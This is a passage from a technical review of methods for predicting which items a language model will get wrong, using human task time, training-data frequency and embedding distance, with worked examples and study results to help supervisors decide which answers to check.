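$$P = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

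Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's *time horizon*, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. This is close to a Rasch model with human time in place of the estimated difficulty, so it can forecast success on a task that no model has tried. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time was typically four to six times shorter than its horizon, or roughly 20 to 30 minutes for o3.

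*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated task difficulty from models' successes and failures on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, without using human times, and then compared these estimates with human times. On METR's tasks, each extra unit of difficulty went with 2.26 times as much human time, and the relation explained 81% of the variation. Kwa and colleagues had used the same tasks, so this is mostly a second analysis of the same evidence.

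The relation was weaker on Cybench, a set of security puzzles with records of how long the first human competitors took to solve each one. Liu and colleagues predicted these times from how hard the puzzles were for models. Although 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the true time, they explained only 45% of the variation. The researchers left out every puzzle that no model solved, so the comparison can't show whether those puzzles also took people the longest.

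### Where human time predicts poorly

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed a later version of METR's data, with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It fitted a curve instead of a straight line to the relation between how long tasks take humans and how hard they are for models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 25-minute task was therefore hardly harder for the models than a 3-minute one, while a five-hour task was much harder than a 30-minute one. The curve also gave better predictions than the straight line for groups of tasks left out of the fit, on all 12 measures used.

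METR's recordings of people at work suggest one possible reason for the flat stretch. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task can therefore take a person longer simply because there is more to read, which is not much of an obstacle for a language model. Errors in the times could also explain the flat stretch, since 29% of them are an expert's estimates, used where METR had no valid measurements.

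Repeated attempts at the same task show that a model's success depends on more than how long the task takes humans. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if the chance of success depended only on the model and the human time. So a model that solves half of all two-hour tasks often solves some of them reliably and fails others reliably, rather than having an even chance on each. A reviewer can't use human time to tell which of these tasks the model will solve.

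Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as an environment that changes during the work or a resource that can run out. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones that take people equally long. A supervisor could record such features alongside the time a task is expected to take a person.

How well human time predicts a model's results also depends on whose time is measured. On a few real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times but were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A company that judges a job's difficulty by how long its own experienced staff take may therefore underestimate the risk of giving it to a model that doesn't know the company's systems.

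### Computer work outside programming

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests agents on 108 long office and creative tasks. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an old report, while new emails change what it has to do. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

Two annotators estimated how long each task would take a person. The researchers called a task easy for people if the estimate was under 30 minutes and hard if it was over two hours. They called a task hard for agents if five models earned less than 30% of the available points on average, and easy if they earned more than 70%. By these definitions, 76.3% of the human-hard tasks were hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of the medium ones and 44.4% of the human-easy ones. Only 11.1% of the human-easy tasks were easy for agents.

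Tasks that take humans longer tend to be harder for agents too, but human time is only a weak predictor of agent difficulty. The percentages fit a set with 38 human-hard tasks, 61 medium ones and 9 easy ones, so the 44.4% probably represents only four tasks. On those counts, about 63% of all the tasks were hard for agents. A reviewer who picked only the human-hard tasks would raise that share to 76%, a small gain for ignoring almost two thirds of the tasks.

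Tasks that are easy for people but that agents fail tend to require good timing or close visual attention. In one travel-booking task, a pop-up drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but the agent works from screenshots, and the button has moved by the time it clicks. Agents also have trouble checking whether an edited video looks right. People handle timing and visual detail almost without effort, so the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of how much of either it requires.

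Nguyen and Fithian mention two other areas where researchers found that the time humans take on a task predicted AI success poorly: understanding videos, and a broad range of economically useful tasks. The strong relation METR found between human time and AI success may therefore be partly specific to software tasks.

### Why the results differ

One reason for the different correlations is the range of difficulty among the items. METR's longest task takes people 108,000 times as long as its shortest, which is nearly 17 doublings. Exam questions have a much narrower range. Suppose they take between half a minute and four minutes, or three doublings. If the slope and the scatter stay the same but the spread of human difficulty shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, a correlation r becomes

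$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.18 (three doublings out of almost 17), r′ is about 0.35, close to what Li and colleagues found for the SAT and the Cambridge test. The exam timings are a guess, and the flat stretch in METR's data shows that the slope is not really constant. Still, the calculation shows that the same relation can produce a correlation of 0.9 over a wide range and 0.35 over a narrow one.

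A supervisor should therefore calculate the correlation on items like the ones the model will receive. If nearly all of a company's tasks take its staff between 5 and 20 minutes, METR's figure for tasks ranging from one second to 30 hours is of little help.

*Saturation*, where nearly every model solves nearly every item, is another reason, especially in the medical exam. When over 90% of models solve three quarters of the questions, those questions differ little in difficulty for models. Even so, the correlation could have been much higher than 0.13. If three quarters of the questions tied as easiest for models and the rest tied as hardest, it could still reach 0.75, provided the hardest quarter for models was also the hardest quarter for students.

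The failures clearly did not fall there. Some of the disorder is probably chance, because the order of the nearly solved questions depends on which one or two of the 21 models answered wrongly. Some may come from the subject, because a medical fact is hard for students if few have memorised it, and that is less of an obstacle for a model trained on vast amounts of text.

The choice of models also affects the result. Kordi and colleagues used thousands of openly released models, most of them well behind the frontier. Li and colleagues used 21 models, among which Llama 2 7B answered 23.0% of the SAT maths questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 92.4%. Weak models supply most of the failures in a pool like this, so the difficulty scale largely describes what they can't do, while someone supervising GPT-5 needs to know about the 7.6% of questions it gets wrong.

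METR's pool had an even wider range of ability, from GPT-2, with a time horizon of two seconds, to o3. A task's average result across such a pool roughly measures how recent a model must be to solve it. That average can closely track how long the task takes humans, even if each model fails some tasks unexpectedly.

Researchers can choose a pool of models that agrees with people about difficulty. Kordi and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Ding and colleagues searched for the subset of models whose difficulty ranking best matched human judgements. Such a subset is useful for producing human-like difficulty labels but bad for predicting failures, because the search removes the disagreements between models and people that a reviewer would otherwise miss.

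### Easy for people, hard for models

The last column of the exam table shows what Li and colleagues call the *brittleness rate*, which is the share of the third of questions easiest for students that fewer than half of the models solved. Reviewers are more likely to overlook errors on these questions than any others. The highest rate was 1.3% in SAT maths, or about 6 of 460 questions. Cambridge reading had about one such question, and the other two exams had none.

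Items that people find easy but most models get wrong are rare among written exam questions. They are much more common in some other tasks, such as visual puzzles and the Spelling Bee.

A reviewer looking for these errors should therefore choose items by the skills they require, because a wide sample of easy written questions will mostly produce correct answers. Good candidates include items that involve reading a tangled drawing, reacting to a moving screen, checking how a video looks or working with the letters inside words.

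But the brittleness rate can't rule out lapses by one particular model, because it counts only questions that most of the 21 models failed. If one model misses an easy question that the other 20 solve, the success rate is still 95%. Even with two failures, the question counts as one that over 90% of models can solve. A supervisor who relied on the pooled figures would put the question among the safest in the exam, even if their own model failed it every time.

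Models do have weaknesses of this kind. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 78.0% of the medical questions correctly, while Microsoft's small Phi-3 got 84.4%. On Cambridge reading, o4-mini scored 90.9% and Phi-3 scored 49.3%. O4-mini's lower medical score might be due to a gap in medical knowledge or a problem with how the test was run. Its supervisor would want to know in either case, but one model's errors barely affect a difficulty estimated from 21 models.

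GPT-5 missed about 36 medical questions and 105 SAT maths questions. Its supervisor needs to know how many of these were easy for students, which the pooled rates don't show. The supervisor can address this by testing the supervised model itself on items that people find easy. If it answers 300 randomly chosen items of this kind without an error, its failure rate on them is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% failure rate would answer all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time. This result applies only to the kind of item tested, so a clean result on written questions doesn't extend to screenshots.

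### When human graders disagree

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, tested whether disagreement between people predicts model errors. Hardy combined 890 results from studies in which language models graded schoolchildren's short written answers. All the studies used the same ten exam questions, and agreement between human graders had also been measured for these questions.

Hardy found no clear relation between how closely human graders agreed with each other on a question and how closely models agreed with the human graders. The estimate was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28, after allowing for the type of model, its size and the differences between studies. Hardy measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large differences in marks more than small ones. Some of the questions that people graded most consistently were among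 the hardest for models to grade.

The interval is wide enough to include a moderate relation in either direction. The 890 results cover only ten questions, so they provide only ten values of human agreement. The absence of a clear relation is still surprising, because inconsistent human marks should by themselves make it harder for a model to match them.

Hardy found that agreement was lower on reading questions than on science questions. Reading questions depend more on interpreting what a child meant, and this dependence predicted where models graded badly better than disagreement among the human graders did.

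Graders may agree perfectly on a question that most pupils get wrong, so disagreement between graders doesn't measure an item's difficulty. Hardy recommends using human agreement to check the quality of the marks, not to predict how a model will perform. For a reviewer, strong disagreement is mainly a warning that the item may have no clear right answer to compare the model's with.

### When human difficulty is a usable baseline

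Even a weak correlation can be better than checking answers at random. Suppose a model fails the 5% of items that are hardest for it, and reviewers check the 20% that are hardest for people. If both kinds of difficulty follow a bell curve, the share of errors they find depends on the correlation as follows:

| Correlation between human and model difficulty | Errors found by checking 20% of items |
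|---|---|
| 0 (random checking) | 20% |
| 0.13 | 28% |
| 0.35 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 98% |

A correlation of 0.35 more than doubles the number of errors found, but over half are still missed. These figures are optimistic if the correlation comes from a pool of models, because each model also makes some errors peculiar to it.

Human difficulty is a reasonable starting point for long, multi-step jobs, particularly in software. The jobs should differ widely in how long people take to finish them, and the people timed should know no more about the setting than the model does. Sorting such jobs into broad bands, such as under half an hour, half an hour to two hours, and over two hours, makes more sense than ranking them by small differences in time.

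Human difficulty is a poor guide for short questions of similar length, for factual subjects in which the model outperforms most people, and for tasks that depend on seeing or timing. School grade and text length should be used only if they have predicted failures on similar items.

Measuring human difficulty well also takes a lot of work. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours, and 21 of their tasks still had only a researcher's estimate of how long they take people. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Because only successful attempts counted, the recorded times for those tasks are probably too short.

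Asking a model to estimate human difficulty is cheaper than measuring it but adds another source of error. Li and colleagues also asked their 21 models to rate how hard each exam question would be for students, and gave them the correct answer. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the students' results, and the best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long people would need for programming tasks and security puzzles. The estimates were bunched too closely for the programming tasks and were consistently too long for the puzzles.

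An organisation that already has human times or error rates can test with little effort whether they predict its own model's failures. It needs a few hundred items with known answers, and it compares the model's failure rates on the items humans found hardest and easiest. If the model fails five times as often on the hardest group, human difficulty is worth using, and any predictor that takes more effort should have to do better.

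## Training-data frequency as a predictor of errors

Training-data frequency is how often an item's subject, answer or type of task appears in the text a model learned from. Unlike human difficulty, it can be estimated without having people attempt the items. It can also differ greatly between items that look equally hard to a person.

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. At each word, training adjusts the model slightly to make the actual next word more probable. A fact that appears in 10,000 documents causes many more of these adjustments than a fact that appears in two, and later adjustments for other facts can undo the few that the rare fact caused. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that a model can often make better predictions about rare subjects by learning what is typical, for example that someone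 born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. The result is a plausible wrong answer when a user asks about one particular person.

A reviewer will often recognise that a minor politician is obscure, but other kinds of rarity are hard to notice. For example, internet users hide spoilers with rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. This makes it over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12, although decoding the two seems like the same task to a person.

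### Four kinds of frequency

Studies of frequency count four different things, and they don't always point to the same items.

| Quantity | High | Low | Needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity frequency: how often the person, place or thing in the question appears | Dante | a forgotten poet | the question |
| Co-occurrence: how often the subject and the correct answer appear together | Dante and Florence | Dante and a minor correspondent | the question and the correct answer |
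| Task frequency: how common the type of task is | sorting words alphabetically | sorting them in reverse | the question |
| Output probability: how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text | an ordinary sentence | the same words shuffled | the correct answer |

The last column matters because a supervisor doesn't have the correct answer to a new item. Only entity frequency and task frequency are directly available before the model answers. Afterwards, the supervisor could count how often the subject appears together with the model's answer, but a typical wrong answer may also appear often with the subject.

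Entity frequency is the easiest measure to use, but it can mislead when a question asks for an obscure detail about a famous subject. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that models were more accurate overall when the question's subject or its answer, each counted separately, appeared more often in the training data. But neither count was related to accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

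A model's answer can also depend on which name the question uses. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models for the same facts under different names. Pythia-12B, an open model, said that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered soccer when the question called him Pepillo II. Accuracy was related to how common the name was and to how common all of the person's names were together. Spelling variants rarely changed the result, while abbreviations and alternative names did so more often.

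### Counting in open and closed training data

Some developers publish the text they trained a model on. Kandpal and colleagues ran software over 2.1 terabytes of such text to identify which person, place or thing each phrase referred to, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each quiz question, they then counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. They read one of these documents for each of 300 questions; 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% had some relevant information. The counts therefore overstate how many documents help answer a question, though they may still rank the questions well.

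*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) checks the documents more closely. It retrieves 100 documents per question with a keyword search, keeps those that contain the text of the answer, and asks a language model whether the passage really answers the question. The last step removes coincidental matches, such as a page that mentions South Carolina because a team lost to it, when the question was who won a championship. Among the questions from one dataset for which the search had found no support, a model trained on this text correctly answered only 0.8%, so the search seems to have missed little. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that a model can sometimes work out an answer from related facts, which even a perfect count of supporting documents would miss.

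When a model's training data is undisclosed, researchers use a stand-in for entity frequency, such as Wikipedia page views or the number of statements about the entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They can also count mentions of the entity in an open collection and assume that the closed one is similar. Kandpal and colleagues supported this assumption by ranking quiz questions by document count in five open collections and finding that the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. A closed collection may still differ if its developer repeated some sources many times or added private ones.

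Task frequency requires a search for mentions of the task. In C4, a large public collection of web text, "alphabetical order" has 95,942 mentions and "reverse alphabetical order" 629. For output probability, a language model scores the correct answer word by word:

$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_i \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

Here each term is the log probability of a word given the words before it.

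### Early results on numbers and facts

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) examines arithmetic, where a number's frequency should not matter to someone who knows the method. The researchers tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and counted how often each number appeared in its training data, an 800-gigabyte text collection called the Pile. After seeing two solved examples, the model multiplied numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. Its overall accuracy was 35.9%, but accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the least common tenth. The gap was 16.8 points for addition, which the model did much better.

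The gap disappeared when the model was almost always right. With eight examples, GPT-J converted decades to years correctly 99.6% of the time, whether the numbers were common or rare. Razeghi and colleagues did not claim that frequency caused the gap. Round numbers like 10 and 20 are both common and easy to multiply, which could explain part of the multiplication result.

Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA quiz questions whose subject and answer appeared together in about 10 training documents, and over 55% of those with about 10,000 such documents.

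Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, asked whether the question alone could predict a failure. They wrote 14,000 questions about entities whose popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, varied widely. Within most types of question, popularity correlated with correct answers at roughly 0.1 for a small model and 0.4 for the largest version of GPT-3 they tested. On the 4,000 least popular questions, that version scored 19%, only slightly better than a much smaller model, which scored 16%.

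"When Not to Trust Language Models" describes a system that looked up a Wikipedia passage only when the popularity of a question's subject was below a threshold. This raised accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of running GPT-3. A supervisor could use the same threshold to decide which answers a person should check.

### Common tasks and probable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pairs of tasks that need the same method but differ in how common they are. On messages encoded by shifting each letter along the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 82% with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, which are both common, but 2% with the rarer shift of two. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse alphabetical order, the rarer task. Ascending and descending order are about equally common in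 C4, a corpus of web text, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well both ways (82% and 80%).

Output probability affected accuracy even when the task stayed the same. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the decoded text was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The probability of the input had a weaker effect.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

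$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

Only one output correctly decodes a coded message, but a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly can produce a wrong one because it is more probable as English. Suppose the model gives the coded message a probability of 0.9 under the correct decoding and 0.1 under a wrong one that is 20 times more probable as English. Multiplying each probability by the decoding's relative probability as English gives 0.9 and 2, so the correct decoding gets a probability of only 0.31. These errors are fluent, which makes them harder for a reviewer to notice.

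In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by having the model sort words that all began with the letter i. The model also sometimes reasoned for much longer on the rare version of a task, even when it got both right. Frequency may therefore have little relation to errors on tasks a model finds easy but still matter on tasks near the limit of its ability. Current models are much stronger than o1-preview, so that limit has moved, and a supervisor would need to repeat the tests on the model in use.

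### A worked example

Suppose a model's chance of answering a factual question depends only on n, the number of training documents that contain the fact:

$$P = \sigma(-2 + \log_{10} n)$$

This is a Rasch model with a document count in place of an estimated difficulty. The chance of success is 0.27 at 10 documents, 0.73 at 1,000 and 0.95 at 100,000.

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, of which 100 concern facts found in 10 documents each, 300 concern facts found in 1,000, and 600 concern facts found in 100,000. The expected numbers of errors are 73, 81 and 28, or 182 in total. A reviewer who checked the 100 questions about the rarest facts would find 73 errors, 40% of the total, compared with about 18 in 100 questions picked at random. Document count predicts errors with an AUROC of about 0.82.

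A rough count can still produce a useful ranking, but the forecasts themselves can be wrong. For example, if the true count is 100 and the estimate is 10, the forecast is 0.27 when it should be 0.50.

If we represent a better model by changing the −2 to 0, errors fall from 182 to 45, but the 100 rarest questions now contain 60% of them. An improvement that makes all questions easier can therefore make frequency more useful for finding the remaining errors.

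### Reasoning, retrieval and scale in current models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but can't recall. They tested 13 models and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after being given the opening of the Wikipedia passage it came from. They then asked for the fact in four ways, including reversed questions, such as which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. To pass a version, a model had to be right in most of its eight attempts.

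GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Reasoning added 11.3 points for the most-viewed fifth and 20.1 for the least-viewed fifth, which narrowed the gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

Popularity still clearly predicts where this model fails, so it can help someone choose what to review. Without reasoning, the model failed 2.4 times as often on rare facts as on popular ones (36.7% versus 15.4%). With reasoning, both rates fell, but the ratio rose to about four (16.6% versus 4.1%). The strict test makes all these rates higher than they would be for a single question.

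Larger models do know far more rare facts than the early studies suggested. Kandpal and colleagues had extrapolated that BLOOM would need over a quintillion parameters to match people on rare questions. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested 32 models on 1,094 questions drawn from web pages that developers' quality filters normally remove. The three strongest models, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, failed outright on only 2% to 3%. (The researchers kept only facts that they could confirm in authoritative public sources, so the most obscure ones are probably missing.)

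Each of these questions had two documented answers, such as 26 and 27 August 1910 for Mother Teresa's birth date. The same three models gave both answers only about half the time. Across the models tested, responses included both answers more often when more documents supported the less common one. Frequency therefore still helps predict failures if leaving out one answer counts as a failure. It helps little if one correct answer is enough, because the strongest models then make too few errors on these questions.

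Popularity is much less useful for predicting errors when a question requires more than recalling a fact. *CommonWhy* (2026) asks models to explain causes using common sense and knowledge of particular entities. GPT-5.1 answered 60.5% correctly for popular entities and 57.1% for obscure ones. A reviewer who checked only answers about obscure entities would find only slightly more errors than one who checked the same number at random.

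Retrieval, which gives the model a relevant document, can weaken or even reverse the effect of frequency. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, open models from the GPT-Neo family did better on rare facts than on common ones. Gu and colleagues tested models with about 2 billion parameters. Without passages, the models were more than twice as accurate on answers found in over 50 documents as on those found in one to five. With passages, they still did better on common facts, but the effect was weaker.

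Real search tools also introduce errors. Kandpal and colleagues' search engine was somewhat worse at finding passages for rare facts, while Mallen and colleagues found that misleading passages could make large models less accurate on questions about popular subjects. A supervisor should therefore measure the relation between popularity and errors again after adding a search tool, because the old popularity threshold may no longer identify the answers most likely to be wrong.

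### Whether frequency causes the errors

Most of this evidence is correlational. Razeghi, Mallen, Calderon, Pan, Gu and their colleagues compared common items with rare ones, which may differ in ways other than frequency. McCoy and colleagues changed the tasks and sentences but kept the method the same, and Nishida and colleagues changed only the name. These comparisons are better controlled, but neither group altered the training data.

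Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, which removed about 30% of C4. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on those that had few, which the first model had mostly got wrong. The second model also had 30% less training, which made it slightly worse in general, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

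Another possibility is that rare items are harder to answer from the text available. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) addressed this in tests of whether small models understood rare words. The test of word meaning included an item only if a large model could work out the word's use from one sentence in the training text. The small models still did worse on rarer words. Words that appeared the same number of times in training were also easier for models trained on 100 million words than for those trained on 10 million, so a frequency threshold set for one model can't simply be applied to another.

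Frequency may also add little to a reviewer's own sense of which facts are obscure. Kandpal and colleagues found that people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but they had the Wikipedia text in front of them. The result shows that the rare questions were clear and well written, not that people know rare facts from memory. A reviewer who picks out unfamiliar names might therefore choose many of the same questions as a page-view count. The advantage over human judgement is probably larger for task frequency and output probability, because people have little reason to notice differences in either.

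Popularity can be misleading when a fact is new. A mayor elected last month may have many page views but not appear in the training data. Badhe and colleagues distinguish such new facts from old ones that few people now write about. A supervisor should separately flag questions about events after the model's training cutoff, however popular the subject.

How well popularity predicts errors also depends on the form of the answer. Mallen and colleagues found that popularity had little relation to accuracy on questions about a subject's country. Models did well even on obscure subjects, apparently because they could guess the country from the name. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measures both the share of known facts about an entity that a model gives and the share of the model's stated facts that are correct. For GPT-5.4, the first share rose from 34% for the least popular group of entities to 47%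 for the most popular, but the second fell from 69% to 62%, so a higher proportion of its statements about the most popular entities were false. This may be because the model attempts more details about well-known subjects.

### Multi-step problems and altered puzzles

Counts of names and numbers in training data are poor predictors of errors on problems that require several steps. A scheduling problem may mention only Monday, Tuesday and three people with common names, yet be difficult because of how its conditions combine. Counting that combination may not help either, because the count may be zero for both easy and hard versions of the problem.

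Altered versions of famous puzzles are a worse case because frequency can make a risky item look safe. In one puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If a user changes the puzzle so that the boat holds all three, the correct answer is one crossing, but the familiar solution has seven. The words and the type of puzzle are all common, so entity frequency and task frequency would both rank the question among the safest items. Only output probability would identify the risk, and estimating it requires the correct answer.

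In a 2023 study, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, or to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, which has no special use. When they chose the numbers so that both formulas had the same correct answers, GPT-4 scored 44% on the first formula and 0% on the second. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that models did worse when told to assume an altered rule, such as a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0.

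These results come from 2023 models, so they show how familiarity can mislead a predictor but not how often current models make such mistakes. A supervisor can measure that by changing one condition in each of a few dozen familiar problems and counting how often the model gives the answer to the original problem. Sorting new items by how unusual they look won't replace this test, because an altered puzzle is likely to lie close to the original in embedding space. A person or model rating how atypical the puzzle is, as on one of the scales in the ADeLe system, has to notice the changed condition first.

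## Embedding density and distance as predictors of errors

An embedding gives every item a position, so a supervisor can look up which past items lie near a new one and how the model did on them. Hundreds of similar past questions provide plenty of evidence about how the model will do on the new one, but the model's result is less certain when the item lies in a sparse region, far from anything the model is known to handle. Unlike frequency counts, this method doesn't need the text the model learned from, and it compares whole questions, not just the names in them.

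The model may get an item right even when its result is hard to predict. For example, a simple addition problem written in Icelandic may be far from every past item and still be easy for the model. Distance measures a lack of evidence, so it predicts errors only if the model fails more often on distant items.

### Choosing what to measure from

Distance from the training data indicates whether an item is new to the model, but researchers can compute it only if the developer has published that data. Papers often use "training data" to mean a much smaller set of examples for one task, as in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). An item far from such a set is unusual for the task, but the model may still have encountered similar items in its own training.

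An item's distance from those the model has answered correctly shows whether it resembles items the model can handle. An item far from all the correctly answered ones may be too hard for the model, or it may be of a kind that nobody has tested.

An item's closeness to several past failures is a warning that the model may get it wrong. Distance from all past failures is reassuring only if the supervisor has tested similar items.

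An item can also be close to both successes and failures. "How many days does February 2096 have?" and "How many days does February 2100 have?" have almost the same wording, but only the second involves the exception to the leap-year rule.

### From a text to a risk score

The first step is to choose the embedding. One option is a semantic text encoder, a separate program trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. It works even if the supervised model is closed, but it will probably place "What is 20 × 30?" close to "What is 27 × 38?", although the second is harder. The alternative is a *hidden state*, the list of numbers inside a language model at some point while it processes a text.

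Next, the supervisor builds the reference set from past items, recording whether the model got each one right under the settings now in use.

The third step is to compute a distance. A common choice is the cosine distance between two embeddings x and y:

$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

Cosine distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The distance from a new item to, for example, its tenth-nearest past item measures how sparse the region around the new item is. If the model's outcomes on the past items are known, the share of failures among the nearest ones is a rough estimate of the risk that the model will fail on the new item. With 6 failures among 20 neighbours, the estimate is 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.10. Using more neighbours reduces this noise but brings in less similar items.

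*Mahalanobis distance* compares an item with the whole reference set at once. It measures how far the item's embedding h is from the set's mean μ, taking account of how widely the set spreads in each direction:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose the embeddings have two unrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, and the mean is (0,0). The points (2,0) and (0,2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are

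$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2^2}{4}} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{2^2}{1}} = 2$$

The second point is more unusual because the reference items spread less in that direction. Some researchers leave out the square root, which gives 1 and 4 but doesn't change the ranking.

Mahalanobis distance can be misleading when the reference items form separate groups. If half of them lie around −10 on some coordinate and half around 10, the mean is 0, so an item at 0 has a distance of 0 even though no reference item is near it. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't have this problem.

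Real embeddings also have thousands of coordinates, and the formula can't be used when there are fewer reference items than coordinates, because Σ then has no inverse. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) describes a version that first compresses the embeddings to fewer coordinates. Another version, *relative Mahalanobis distance*, takes the item's distance from the task's examples and subtracts its distance from a large collection of general text. If these distances are 30 and 28, the difference is only 2, because the item is unusual as text of any kind. If the distance from general text is 12 instead, the difference is 18, and the item is unusual for this task in particular.

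Finally, the supervisor turns the distance into a risk, using items with known results that were not in the reference set, by fitting

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D)$$

With α = −3 and β = 1, the risk is 0.12 at a distance of 1 and 0.27 at a distance of 2. If the fitted β is close to 0, distance doesn't help predict errors on these items.

These methods do not have a strong record with language models. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier results for text generation as notably poor.

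### Comparing an answer with earlier correct answers

In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) got better results by comparing answers to problems that share the same logic. They took 100 templates from each of three datasets, covering school maths, finance and engineering. In one template, the task is to work out how long someone needs to peel and sauté a quantity of food, and the name, food and numbers vary. The researchers generated 1,000 variants of each template and gave them to seven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

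For each template, they collected up to 200 answers that the model got right. They averaged the model's hidden states over each answer and computed the Mahalanobis distance of every other answer from this set. They also measured edit distance, the number of words, numbers and symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn an answer into the most similar correct one, adjusted for length. The table gives the AUROC of these scores for Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open models.

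| Score | School maths | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of the answer | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Edit distance to the most similar correct answer | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Distance to the tenth-nearest correct answer | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the prompt alone | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The researchers compared failures only with successes from the same template, so differences in difficulty between templates can't have inflated the scores. In the examples they read, answers at medium distance typically contained small arithmetic slips, while the most distant ones often went badly wrong.

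The first three scores need the finished answer and a stock of correct answers to the same kind of problem. They would suit a company whose model does the same calculation thousands of times with different figures. People could check the first few hundred answers, then concentrate on later answers that look unlike the correct ones. Some of these would be false alarms, since a correct answer reached by an unusual method is also distant from the other correct answers.

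### Before the answer exists

A supervisor who wants a warning before the model answers can use only the distances in the last row of the table, which are computed from the prompt alone. Across the three Llama models, their AUROCs were 0.52 to 0.58, little better than guessing.

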